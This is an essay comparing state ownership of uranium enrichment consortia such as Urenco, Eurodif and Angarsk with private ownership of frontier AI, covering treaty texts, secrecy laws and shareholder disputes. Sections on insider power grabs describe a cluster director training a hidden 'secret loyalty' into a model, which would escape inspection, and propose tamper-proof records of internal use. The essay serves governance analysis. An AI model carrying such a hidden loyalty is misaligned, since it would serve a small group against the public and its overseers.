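# State Shareholders in Nuclear Consortia and Private Owners of Frontier AI

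## Two kinds of owner and two kinds of power grab

Uranium enrichment consortia are companies that turn natural uranium into reactor fuel and are jointly owned by parties from several countries, mostly governments and state companies. Urenco, Eurodif and the International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk in Siberia often serve as models in proposals for joint international ownership of the computers that train advanced AI. Governments built these consortia largely with other governments in mind. Private companies develop most frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, and some of the people best placed to misuse it already run those companies.

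### Enrichment, and why states shared it

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In a gas centrifuge, a rotor spins uranium gas at high speed, the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas near the axis, now slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Each machine raises the share very little, so a plant links many of them in chains called cascades.

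What uranium can be used for depends on how highly it is enriched. The German government told members of parliament that the plant at Gronau, Germany, may ship uranium enriched to at most 5% (Bundestag, *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company*, 2026). Some newer fuels are enriched to 10%, or to just under 20%. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to around 90%.

Enriching uranium from 5% to 90% uranium-235 takes less work than it seems. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235. To reach 5%, a plant must discard about 860 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 140. To reach 90%, it must then discard only about 132 more. This is an idealised sum, because real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting that a bomb requires. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs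 and Rengifo, 2013) stresses that centrifuges that supply power stations can also produce uranium for weapons.

This is a current issue as well as a Cold War one. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help make reactor fuel for defence purposes. British submarine reactors burn weapons-grade uranium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). The panel reads Urenco's founding treaty as forbidding the company to make such uranium for bombs, but not for submarines.

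Proposals for common ownership of nuclear activities date back to 1946, when the American diplomat Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the raw material. Loukianova writes in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk* that contemporaries thought the plan too idealistic. Interest revived after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium diverted from a civilian programme, and studies followed for over a decade. An expert group of the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, concluded in 2005 that most of them came to nothing, mainly because governments could not agree on what a country must promise before it could take part.

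That group also described the fear behind the newer schemes, which was that a country would acquire an enrichment plant for ostensibly peaceful purposes, withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, and keep the plant. Specialists call this breakout, and North Korea had come closest to it. Under a shared scheme, a country could own part of a plant abroad and receive fuel from it without handling the technology, so it would have less reason to build its own.

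The dangers that these studies examined came mostly from states. One study from the 1970s even listed "host country obstruction", meaning obstruction by the state where the plant stands, among the problems of a shared plant. But the IAEA group conceded that states that wanted nuclear weapons had mostly pursued them directly through dedicated programmes, and had misused civil plants in only a few instances. Security was also never the sole motive, since the three Urenco governments wanted to pool and commercialise Europe's work on centrifuges as well.

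### Three consortia and their owners

Urenco grew out of the Treaty of Almelo, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed in 1970. It now runs centrifuge plants in those three countries and the United States. According to Urenco's *Governance*, its board manages the business, while a Joint Committee of government representatives supervises it on nuclear proliferation and has no part in daily operations.

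Eurodif, founded in 1973, built one enrichment plant in France and sold its output to France, Belgium, Iran, Italy and Spain, which had all helped pay for it. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* recounts that the foreign partners did not help run the plant and had no access to the technology.

Russia and Kazakhstan set up the Angarsk centre in 2007, and Ukraine and Armenia joined later. The centre offers its members assured access to enrichment without transferring the sensitive technology to them, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*.

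The shareholdings have changed over time, so the table gives each company's at one date. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* quotes the Eurodif figures from a 1977 report for the American government. The Angarsk figures come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010) and predate Armenia's entry.

| Consortium | Owner | Share | State or private |
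|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco (November 2026) | British government | one third | State |
| | Dutch government | one third | State |
| | E.ON and RWE, German utilities | one third, split equally | Private |
| Eurodif (1977) | France | 28% | State |
| | Sofidif (60% France, 40% Iran) | 25% | State |
| | Italy | 25% | Listed by country only |
| | Belgium | 11% | Listed by country only |
| | Spain | 11% | Listed by country only |
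| Angarsk centre (October 2010) | Rosatom, Russia | 80% | State |
| | Kazakhstan | 10% | State |
| | Nuclear Fuel, Ukraine | 10% | State |

Private companies own a third of Urenco, so its ownership differs only in degree from that of frontier AI companies. Urenco's private owners hold a minority stake and work under a treaty, unlike those of AI companies. They have also caused little trouble. Hibbs and Rengifo found in 2013 that the German shareholders had not challenged the governments' authority over secret technology.

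Even that minority stake may pass to the state. On 13 November 2026, taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026) and BÖRSE ONLINE carried agency reports that the German government plans to buy the utilities' third for geostrategic reasons. The day before, a new €4 billion item for stakes in energy companies had appeared in the draft budget for 2027. Neither the government nor the utilities would comment. If the purchase goes through, states will own all of Urenco, and it will resemble the AI industry less than it does now.

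The Angarsk centre is easily confused with another joint venture between Russia and Kazakhstan, called simply the Uranium Enrichment Center. Kazakhstan sold all but one of its shares in the latter, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). It stayed in the Angarsk centre. Accounts differ on what Angarsk's members give up. Loukianova reports that the charter obliges them to forgo enrichment at home, whereas the IAEA says the project leaves national programmes unrestricted.

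### Clusters, weights and the companies that have them

An AI cluster is a large group of linked AI chips, usually in a data centre, that a developer uses to train or run models. Training adjusts an enormous set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model performs well. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

A computing cluster resembles an enrichment plant in that both are large, expensive and hard to move, but their products differ. Inspectors can weigh uranium and find that a kilogram is missing, whereas copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place. AI also has no obvious counterpart to the 5% limit at Gronau, since the same weights on the same chips can help a user debug a program or break into one.

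In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. "Private" here means not owned by a state, so it includes Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, trades on the stock market. Chinese companies make the best models with freely downloadable weights, which are some months behind the strongest publicly available ones. Anyone who has the chips can run these downloadable models, because getting the weights is no longer a barrier.

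### Seizure by a government, seizure from within

Here, a power grab means an attempt by a person or small group to gain political power illegitimately. They may be part of a government or of the organisation that operates the technology. Suppose three governments own an AI cluster in equal shares and build it in one of their countries.

In a government power grab, the leader of the host state sends troops to the site or signs a decree, and tells the staff they now work for the host alone. The other two governments would probably know within hours. They could stop the supply of replacement chips, impose sanctions or start up a second cluster elsewhere. If they had planned ahead, they might have kept some essential component or key out of the host's reach. Any of these measures could be enough to deter a seizure. Joint ownership helps because it gives the partners a legal claim, a reason to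 care and possibly some leverage.

A power grab can also happen without troops. The cluster's director and two senior engineers, who already have the passwords, could copy the weights, keep the strongest model for their own use, or train a secret loyalty into the next one, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person's or group's interests. They could do this without anyone crossing a border or any shares changing hands. The three governments' representatives would meet the following month as usual and read a report that the director wrote. A rule that all three must agree to important decisions wouldn't stop insiders who act without asking. The partners couldn't use their leverage either, because they wouldn't know that anything had happened.

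The distinction matters only if insiders are a serious danger, and some researchers think they are. In April 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups*. The paper ranks the leaders of AI projects with heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI's help, and considers project leaders the greatest risk for secret loyalties. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking, far beyond the models available at the time. Some of its scenarios also require armies or ministries to have handed work over to AI. The paper considers the danger significantly higher when a single project leads the field, which is a warning for joint ownership. If three governments merged their efforts into one cluster, it would be harder for any of them to take the technology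 for itself, but the cluster's director might be left without a rival.

In the 1970s an insider in the enrichment industry, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, stole centrifuge know-how while working for a Dutch subcontractor. It later turned up in secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran. The case is poor evidence about coups, because Khan was not trying to take over the Dutch government and his theft served another state. It is better evidence about access, because the treaty and the shareholdings governed Urenco's owners, while Khan had no shares or vote and got the know-how through his job.

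A single plot can combine both kinds of power grab. A president might pressure a company's chief executive, or an executive might win a minister's support. Joint owners might then detect the political part of the plot but miss the technical part.

### Profit, votes and possession

Joint ownership usually combines a right to profit, a right to vote on what the company does, and physical possession of the plant. An owner can easily have one of these without the others, but people who recommend joint ownership often treat it as a single thing.

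A shareholder can control a majority of the votes with less than half of the economic interest, as France may have done in Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect interest was 10%. France owned the other 60% of Sofidif and 28% of Eurodif directly, for a total interest of 43%. If France, as the majority owner, decided how Sofidif voted, it controlled Sofidif's 25% of the votes as well as its own 28%, for a total of 53%.

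Iran held its stake in Eurodif through Sofidif. Sofidif's holding earned £12 million in dividends in 2005, and in 2006 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation was still replacing Iran's representatives on Sofidif's board, according to documents described in the Sunday Herald's *Iran has shares in French nuclear facility*. Yet Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran. The plant was in France and operated under French law alone, which Iran could not change through seats on Sofidif's board.

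Voting power can also be separate from share ownership. The German government owns none of Urenco at present, but it has a veto on the Joint Committee, which decides by unanimity. E.ON and RWE own a third of the company and have no seat on that committee. Some AI companies' charters also give founders or trustees votes out of proportion to their financial stake. A veto gives its holder little knowledge of what happens inside the company. When members of the Bundestag asked in 2026 how many centrifuges Urenco had replaced at Gronau, the government declined to say, citing trade secrets and the need to protect the technology. When they asked what the investments there cost, it replied that it does not supervise the company's business planning.

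Possession is the hardest of the three for a distant owner to get. The Angarsk centre contracts with a Russian plant for its enrichment, and Russia planned to install no new centrifuges for it, so its members own shares in the plant's customer. Ukraine paid 2.6 million roubles (less than $100,000 at the time) for its 10% of the centre. Urenco does not fully possess the machines it operates. The Enrichment Technology Company, which Urenco owns jointly with the French company Orano, controls the centrifuge designs, and in principle the plants are "black boxes" to the companies that run them, as Hibbs and Rengifo explain. This arrangement is relevant to the design of AI clusters because it limits what the operator's own staff can learn, whoever the shareholders are.

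In practice, whoever can log in, copy the weights and start a training run controls an AI cluster. A government with a third of the shares would have a claim on the profits and a vote at meetings, but the director and the engineers would control the machine. The question for any plan of joint ownership is whether the owners can use their votes to restrain those people in time, or only to protect themselves from one another.

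## The treaty texts behind Urenco and whom they bind

The Treaty of Almelo places duties on three governments and, in a few articles, on the companies they set up together. It names no director, engineer or private shareholder. Its obligations apply to people who work with centrifuges only through national laws, licences and company rules.

### What the Treaty of Almelo requires

The treaty took effect on 19 July 1971, and Urenco became an English private limited company six weeks later. The UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971) contains the full text, which has seventeen articles and two annexes.

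Article I(3) gives each country the right to an equal interest in the joint companies, which it can take up itself or through "commercial entities nominated by it". The treaty therefore allowed state ownership but did not require it. If all three governments had nominated private firms, the same treaty would have applied to a wholly private Urenco.

Article II(5) lists the matters on which the Joint Committee decides, including safeguards (the inspections and accounts that verify peaceful use), secrecy rules, exports of technology or material from the three countries, and the sites of major plants. Under Article II(5)(e), the committee also approves the companies' founding documents and composition, and decides on any changes to them. Under Article II(7), it may put these decisions into effect by sending the companies directives that they have a duty to carry out.

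The list does not include appointing managers or running the plants day to day. The committee can issue directives only on listed matters, and under Article II(2) only if all three representatives agree. Requiring unanimity prevents any government from being outvoted, but it can also protect Urenco's managers. If two governments wanted to order them to stop something that the third was content with, the committee could not issue the directive.

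Under Article III, no government may exploit the centrifuge commercially outside the joint companies or help anyone else to do so. A government that wants a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint companies, and may go ahead alone only if they have not accepted within four months. The companies must do their best to meet every order for enrichment from customers in the three countries. Because the article's restrictions apply to governments, a private firm that developed a centrifuge without any government's help would not breach it, though national nuclear law might still stop the firm.

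Article V and Annex II deal with secrecy. Each government chooses an agency to protect secret material on its territory to at least an agreed minimum standard. The Joint Committee can demand reports from these agencies at any time. Visitors to restricted areas need clearance in their own country and a written accreditation sent in advance, which states how long they may stay and the secrecy level of the material they may see.

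In Article VI, the governments undertake that nothing from the collaboration will help a state without nuclear weapons to get them, and that the joint companies will not produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons. The second limit depends on the uranium's purpose, which matters for Britain's 2026 request for defence fuel. Article VI(1) mentions only states as recipients, so its wording does not cover a private group that wanted a bomb for itself, but the ban on making the uranium applies whoever the customer is.

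To verify all this, Article VII relies on inspections by Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), Britain's own accounting for nuclear material, and any further obligations to the IAEA. Government representatives also visit one another to check that the procedures work.

Under Article VIII, a dispute goes first to the Joint Committee and then to direct talks. If both fail, any government involved can take it to a panel of three arbitrators unless another government objects on security grounds. The panel decides by majority, and its decision is final. Only governments can bring a case. The companies can ask the Joint Committee what the treaty means, but employees and minority shareholders have no standing.

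Since 1981, Article XV has allowed any of the three governments to leave on one year's notice. Under Article XVII, a government that left would still be bound by the rules on secrecy, weapons and safeguards until the governments had agreed on replacements. They would have to negotiate who kept the plants, and the host state would start those talks with a plant on its own soil.

### From the treaty to the employee

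Only governments are parties to the treaty, so an engineer who leaks a centrifuge drawing breaks national law rather than the treaty. The Netherlands had kept its centrifuge project secret since 1961, but only through internal rules. In June 1971, a month before the treaty took effect, it issued a secrecy decree under its Nuclear Energy Act. The ministers' note to the decree, in Staatsblad's *Geheimhoudingsbesluit Kernenergiewet* (1971), lists the treaty's Article V and Annex II among the reasons for it.

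The decree applies to anyone who holds the secret information or equipment. Holders must secure the buildings, employ only people the interior minister considers reliable, and show staff only the secrets their work requires. If ministers ask, they must keep a register of who had which document and for how long. They must also appoint a security officer and report suspected espionage at once.

The Dutch Criminal Code supplies the offences, so the decree sets no prison terms itself. Information under the decree is automatically a state secret. Giving it to an unauthorised person, publishing it, or taking or keeping it without authority is then a crime, and a court may not ask whether the state really needed the secrecy. The ministers wanted these duties to bind current and former employees as well as licence holders. They also pointed out that licences would not cover every relevant factory,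 since one that makes centrifuges may handle no uranium and so need no licence. Staatsblad's *Besluit van 19 juni 2009 tot wijziging van het Besluit kerninstallaties* (2009) shows that the decree was still in use in 2009, when the government amended it to carry out a revised convention on the protection of nuclear material.

The enrichment plant at Almelo needs a licence, and its employees undergo security screening because they hold what Dutch law calls positions of trust. These details come from the Dutch economics ministry's memorandum on a draft law on Urenco. The government gazette, Staatscourant, later printed both in *Advies Raad van State inzake het voorstel van wet tot uitvoering van* (2017). Urenco's *Contractorreglement* (2023), the rules for outside firms that work on its Dutch site, lists keeping the company's data secret as one of its purposes.

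Britain states its penalties most plainly. Section 80 of the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* lets a minister prohibit the disclosure of enrichment technology, and anyone who breaches the prohibition faces up to seven years in prison, a fine, or both. *The Uranium Enrichment Technology (Prohibition on Disclosure) Regulations 2004* brought the prohibition into force in August 2004.

Under these regulations, a person commits an offence by disclosing enrichment equipment, software or know-how intending to help someone enrich uranium, or make, adapt or test enrichment machines. A person who makes such a disclosure recklessly also commits an offence, whether they saw the risk, did not care about it, or never thought about a risk that was obvious. The ban applies to everyone in Britain, and to British nationals and companies anywhere in the world. It exempts information already lawfully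 public, licensed exports, and disclosures that help bodies such as the IAEA to test or evaluate equipment.

Section 79 of the Act sets the same seven-year maximum for disclosures that might endanger the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material. Section 77 lets the government require operators to submit a security plan, keep to it and obey ministerial directions, and offences under the rules carry up to two years in prison. *The Nuclear Security (Secretary of State Security Directions) Regulations 2018* (2018) provide for such directions and also cover enrichment equipment and software. The Dutch ministry described the legal frameworks in Britain, Germany and the United States as comparable to the Dutch one.

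Enforcement of all these laws depends on the host state. Under Annex II, the country where the leak happened is solely responsible for investigating and prosecuting it. The other governments may provide evidence, and they have a right to know whether a prosecution followed and how it ended. In England and Wales, a prosecution for disclosure can start only with the consent of the Attorney General, a member of the government. A minister can also authorise any disclosure that the 2004 regulations would otherwise prohibit.

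This arrangement works against an employee who acts alone, because the host government has every reason to prosecute. It works much less well if a minister supports the employee. The minister could authorise the disclosure, or the Attorney General could refuse consent to prosecute. The partner governments could then only complain to the Joint Committee, where the host has a veto.

### The United States and France

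The three governments extended the system twice, to the United States, where a Urenco plant was planned, and to another country whose company would become a partner. The Treaty of Washington, which they signed with the United States on 24 July 1992, allowed secret information about the plant to enter the country under the same conditions as in Europe. The plant, in New Mexico, began operating in 2010.

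The United States became host to a plant but did not become an owner of Urenco or a member of the Joint Committee. According to the Dutch ministry's memorandum, the treaty changed neither the collaboration between the three original governments nor the shareholdings, and Urenco's technology was to arrive in the United States as a "black box". However, Hibbs and Rengifo report that a few people at the American nuclear regulator and at Urenco's American subsidiary received some secret design information, which the regulator needed to judge whether the plant was safe.

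France joined through the Treaty of Cardiff, signed on 12 July 2005. The French company Areva, whose enrichment business is now part of Orano, wanted centrifuges to replace an older plant and bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company. The treaty, published in the UK government's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain and* (2007), creates a Quadripartite Committee of the four governments, which also decides unanimously and can issue binding directives to the Enrichment Technology Company. France undertakes that plants on its territory using the technology will not make uranium for weapons and will stay under IAEA safeguards.

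The 2005 Cardiff treaty goes further than the 1970 Almelo treaty in several places. Article III of Almelo forbids only governments to develop centrifuges commercially outside the joint companies, whereas Cardiff also requires governments to make sure that Urenco and Areva don't. After a leak, the investigating agency must also tell its partners what it has done to prevent another. Staff need clearance and a work-related reason to see information graded confidential or above, and people who are not nationals of the four countries also need the committee's agreement.

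Article VII(2) of the Cardiff treaty, the provision that matters most for ownership, requires the governments to ensure that no present or future shareholder, direct or indirect, gets access to secret information "by reason of such shareholding". The article makes no exception for state shareholders. A government's officials may see secrets because they supervise the company and hold the right clearance, but not because the government owns shares.

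The Cardiff treaty runs for 30 years from July 2006 and then renews automatically for ten years at a time, unless a government gives at least a year's notice before the renewal date. That makes it harder to leave than the Almelo treaty. A similar treaty, signed in Paris in 2011, would have let Areva build its own plant in the United States.

### Whether state ownership made the treaty binding

Hibbs and Rengifo argued in 2013 that a sale of Urenco's shares was unlikely to spread the company's technology, because the governments are responsible for protecting it whoever the shareholders are. People who hold up Urenco as a model often assume instead that the governments control the technology because they own the company.

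The Dutch ministry was less confident. In a 2014 memorandum, written when Urenco's other owners wanted to sell, it asserted that the governments could enforce the Joint Committee's decisions only through their majority shareholding. It cited analyses by the British, Dutch and German authorities, which concluded that the three states could no longer meet their treaty obligations without a joint majority.

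Suppose, to illustrate the ministry's point, that the committee refuses a site for a new plant in a fourth country and Urenco's board goes ahead anyway. Export controls might stop the centrifuges at the border, but the treaty contains no fine for a disobedient company, and its arbitrators hear only disputes between governments. In an English company, shareholders with most of the votes can normally replace the directors. Britain and the Netherlands own two thirds of Urenco, so its directors know they could lose their jobs if they defy the committee.

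Germany, with a veto but no shares, depends on British and Dutch votes to make Urenco obey orders that it helped to write.

The ministry was arguing for a new law, so it had a motive to stress the weakness of the existing rules. It had also wanted to keep the shares in government hands. Even so, the Council of State, the independent body that advises the Dutch government on legislation, agreed that shareholding was the most effective protection at the time. The ministry also conceded that national law was in principle enough for the subsidiaries that run the plants, and that a change of shareholders would not affect those laws.

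Hibbs and Rengifo can be right, and so can the ministry, because they were mostly concerned with different obligations. Criminal law and screening protect the designs, and they apply to an engineer in the same way whoever owns the company. Licences govern what happens at a plant. The Joint Committee decides on exports, sites and changes of ownership. The shares matter mainly at the parent company in England, which directs plants in several countries and makes decisions that no single licence covers.

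Owning shares is only one way for a state to control even the parent company. The draft law would have given a Dutch minister comparable powers over a new Dutch parent company, whether or not the state owned any of it. The minister could have vetoed any proposed director, and an appointment made despite a veto would have been void. The minister could also have suspended a director on suspicion of a threat to the public interest, and extended these rules to other posts in the group. Fines would have reached €100 million or a tenth of turnover, whichever was higher, and up to €1 million for an individual who ordered or directed an offence.

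The ministry also considered a golden share, which would have given the governments special vetoes without a large holding. It preferred legislation because officials can enforce a law with fines and prosecutions. The Council of State thought the government might still be wise to keep a substantial stake, at least at first, so that it could take a direct part in choosing directors.

None of these powers became law, so the ministry's 2014 account is still accurate. The governments bound themselves to the treaty by signing it, and national law made it binding on employees. State ownership did neither, but it gave the governments a way to make the parent company obey the treaty.

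The Dutch state's stake did little to stop A. Q. Khan, who stole centrifuge know-how after both the treaty and the Dutch secrecy decree had come into force. The decree already required screening and limited staff to the secrets they needed for their work.

### The position of E.ON and RWE

E.ON and RWE hold their third of Urenco through a holding company, Uranit UK Limited. They are not parties to the Treaty of Almelo, so it affects them mainly through Urenco. The Joint Committee had to approve Urenco's founding documents, and it must agree to any change in those documents or in the company's composition. Hibbs and Rengifo take this requirement to cover any sale of shares. Urenco must also carry out the committee's directives, even if the German shareholders object. With a third of the votes, they cannot outvote the British and Dutch governments at a shareholders' meeting.

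The utilities also have no right to the technology. Under the Cardiff treaty, their shares do not entitle them to access the secrets, and any employee who obtained and leaked those secrets would commit a crime. If a utility helped another country to build a bomb, the German government would have to answer for it to its partners, because Article VI obliges each government to prevent this "jointly and separately". The Dutch Council of State described the German stake as private or semi-private but under the German government's control. That control presumably rests on regulation and on the government's vote in the Joint Committee.

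This was enough for decades, but its limits became visible when the governments tried to change the rules. In the summer of 2016, after difficult negotiations, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands agreed on a package that included the Dutch draft law. The package required a new corporate structure for Urenco, and Germany insisted that this structure rule out a stock-market listing. Every shareholder had to support the change, but E.ON and RWE refused, mainly because they wanted to keep the option of a listing. In June 2017 the Dutch economics minister reported that the bill could not go to parliament.

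Two private companies had thus blocked a reform that all three governments had agreed on. The treaty lets governments stop the owners from changing the company, but it does not let them force the owners to accept a change, because the committee's directives go to the companies and not to their shareholders. The governments could still have passed separate national laws, but the scheme they had negotiated could not go ahead. A government that enters an AI project with private partners would be wise to secure its powers over directors in the founding documents, because the partners could refuse to grant them later.

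### What the texts foresee managers doing

These treaties and laws were written with certain kinds of misconduct in mind. The table shows how they deal with some acts that a manager at Urenco might attempt.

| Act by a manager | Provision |
|---|---|
| Giving centrifuge designs to an outsider | A crime in Britain and the Netherlands |
| Keeping secret documents without authority | A crime in the Netherlands |
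| Making weapons-grade uranium for bombs | Article VI(2) of Almelo, with inspections under Article VII |
| Exporting technology without approval | Article II(5)(d) of Almelo, and national export law |
| Ignoring a Joint Committee directive | Breach of Article II(7) of Almelo, which sets no penalty |
| Misleading the Joint Committee | No specific provision in Almelo |
| Using authorised access to gain political power | No specific provision in any of these texts |

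The texts give leaks by far the most attention. Annex II of the Treaty of Almelo requires a government to report a loss or suspected leak without delay. The national laws punish the person responsible, even if the leak was careless, as the British definition of recklessness shows. Copying an AI model's weights for a rival would be much the same kind of act, and a legislature could write a similar offence for it.

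The rules on honest reporting are less extensive. Urenco's executives meet the Joint Committee periodically, and the national agencies owe it reports on secrecy. For much of the rest, the committee depends on what the company tells it. British law covers one narrow case, in which permission for a disclosure is void from the start if someone obtained it with false or incomplete information. The Dutch draft law would have gone further, imposing formal duties to supply information and requiring the board to explain it in person if necessary. The ministry modelled these duties on what Urenco already did in practice, which suggests that the committee had been relying on habit and goodwill.

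The last row of the table is the relevant one for a power grab. General criminal law would apply to a coup, but the treaties and secrecy laws contain nothing aimed at a director who stays in his job, discloses nothing to outsiders and uses what he is already allowed to use. There was little need for such a rule, because a director who wanted to use an enrichment plant for his own ends would have to make highly enriched uranium and take it away, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing.

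The director of an AI cluster could use the strongest model for his own purposes, or build a secret loyalty into the next one, without removing any chips or weights. A law against disclosure would not cover either act, and an inspector who checked only that the chips and weights were in place would not detect them. A treaty for such a cluster would need rules on internal use, with records that the director cannot alter and someone outside his control to read them. The only precedent for this in the Urenco texts is the Dutch register of who held which secret and for how long.

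## Case histories of governments as shareholders

A government's shares in an enrichment consortium have been most useful when the host state still needed something from that government. At Eurodif, France had the plant and had already received Iran's money, so Iran had little to bargain with. Britain, which hosts a Urenco plant, is less free to ignore its partners than France was, because its plan to make submarine fuel will probably depend on centrifuges from a company that those partners help to own. Russia, which hosts the Angarsk enrichment centre, has invaded Ukraine, one of the centre's members.

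### Eurodif and Iran

Iran entered Eurodif as a lender as well as a shareholder. In 1974 Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi lent $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, a state agency, to build Eurodif's enrichment plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment, as Arms Control Today recounts.

Eurodif could supply about 8 million separative work units a year. The industry uses this unit to measure enrichment by the effort of separating the two kinds of uranium rather than by the weight of the product. By the mid-2000s, Eurodif was exporting fuel to almost 100 reactors, so Iran's tenth of the output would have kept about ten reactors running.

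The shah wanted a larger part in the next plant. In 1975 the Eurodif countries set up a second company, Coredif, to study future demand and build another plant if the results justified it. Eurodif held 51% of Coredif, France 29% and Iran 20%, according to the 1977 report that Barzashka quotes. Iran also held an indirect 5% through Eurodif, for a total of about a quarter.

Eurodif's plant started up in 1979, the year of Iran's revolution. The new leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had no interest in nuclear power at first, and Iran cancelled its agreement with Eurodif and stopped paying. It then demanded its $1 billion back with interest. France replied that Iran owed it money beyond the $180 million, for enrichment that the shah had ordered and the new government had cancelled.

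The dispute reached the French courts when Eurodif and other companies tried to freeze the loan repayments that the French Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran, to cover their own claims. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, a case report that Cambridge University Press put online in 2021, sets out the questions the judges had to consider: whether Iran's immunity as a foreign state protected the money, whether building and financing a uranium plant was a commercial activity, and whether Iran had waived its immunity by agreeing to arbitration. In 1984 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled that a foreign state's assets are normally safe from seizure, but that judges can make an exception for money assigned to the commercial activity in dispute.

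A company in which Iran indirectly held a 10% stake was therefore asking the host state's courts to freeze money that an agency of that state owed Iran.

Iran and France settled at the end of 1991. By then Iran wanted nuclear fuel after all and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was already under Western sanctions and had no working power reactor.

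Iran had several separate claims on Eurodif and France, and they fared very differently.

| Iran's claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Repayment of the $1 billion loan | France repaid $1.6 billion in total, including interest |
| Purchase of 10% of the enriched uranium | Eurodif delivered none |
| Enrichment worth the $180 million paid in 1977 | Eurodif delivered none, and French firms received compensation for Iran's cancelled orders |
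| Indirect 10% interest in Eurodif, through Sofidif | Iran kept it and was still drawing dividends in the 2000s |

Iran did best as a creditor, though not very well. If France had paid the whole $1.6 billion in 1991, the interest would have come to less than 3% a year over 17 years. American consumer prices nearly tripled in that time, so the repayment would have bought much less than the shah's original loan. The return was somewhat better if France paid some of the money earlier.

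As a shareholder in Eurodif, Iran had almost no influence over deliveries. Its indirect 10% stake gave it an interest in Eurodif's profits but not a vote. The vote belonged to Sofidif, a holding company owned 60% by France and 40% by Iran.

French company law requires a two-thirds majority to change a company's statutes, so Iran's 40% stake in Sofidif was probably enough to block such a change there. But Iran could not decide how Sofidif voted at Eurodif, and Sofidif's 25% stake in Eurodif was too small to block a change of statutes anyway.

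More votes would not have helped Iran much. If Iran had owned all of Sofidif and persuaded Italy, Belgium and Spain to support delivery, the four countries would have had 72% of Eurodif's votes to France's 28%, enough to win an ordinary vote on shipping the uranium. But the uranium would still have been in France, and only French law governed the plant, so the French government could have stopped the shipment without winning a vote.

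A blocking minority also could not get Iran what it wanted, because it can only prevent a company from acting. Iran wanted Eurodif to deliver fuel, which required the host state's consent.

Iran's shares in Eurodif did have some value. They survived a revolution, a decade of litigation, and sanctions, perhaps as much because of French property law as because of any voting right. Eurodif also supplied Belgium, Italy and Spain, which had no more access to the technology than Iran did. The arrangement worked for countries on good terms with France, which were also the countries that least needed protection from France.

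Iran's government cites the episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable and as a reason to enrich uranium at home. The episode is weaker evidence than Iran claims, because Iran cancelled first and later asked for fuel under a contract it had abandoned. A member that had kept all its promises would have been a better test of how France treated its partners.

### The Angarsk centre and Ukraine's shares

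The Angarsk centre grew out of another attempt to interest Iran in a plant abroad. In November 2005 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, went to Tehran to propose a jointly owned enrichment venture on Russian soil. Iran dismissed the offer and announced it would resume its own enrichment work. In January 2006 President Vladimir Putin broadened the idea to a network of international centres open to any country that wanted nuclear power, as Loukianova describes.

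Russia and Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement for the international enrichment centre in 2007. Sergei Kiriyenko, the head of Russia's atomic energy agency, said any country could join by signing a similar agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *International enrichment centre agreement signed*. Two state companies, Russia's Tekhsnabeksport and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom, formed the company as a joint venture that September.

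Russia planned to keep 51% and sell the rest abroad. By November 2008 Kazatomprom had 10%, and Russia had set aside another 10% each for the company that runs Armenia's Metsamor nuclear plant and for Ukraine's state-owned Nuclear Fuel. No one had taken the remaining 19%. Uzbekistan had declined, and Iran apparently did not seriously consider a renewed invitation. Russian officials had reportedly offered India shares in place of payments for reactor fuel, but Russia then decided to admit only parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India has not signed.

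Russian company law requires three quarters of the votes to change a joint-stock company's charter, so these sales affected whether foreign members could block a change. They could have done so with 49% between them if they acted together, but the 20% they held in October 2010 was not enough.

Members receive access to enrichment, dividends and a seat on the management board, where the IAEA has observer status, but they have no access to the technology. Russia had already added the plant to the list of sites that the IAEA could inspect, but in talks with the agency over inspections it was also anxious to protect its centrifuge secrets. In 2007 the plant could supply about 2.5 million separative work units a year, roughly a tenth of Russia's capacity. The members' board has no authority over the plant because the centre is only its customer.

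The Russian government seems to have understood that shares alone would not reassure customers. In September 2007 Kiriyenko announced that Russia would also pay for a reserve of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk, enough to load two large reactors. The IAEA would control the reserve and could supply a country whose usual supplier had cut it off for political reasons. Russia would not decide when to release this fuel, though the fuel would still be in Siberia.

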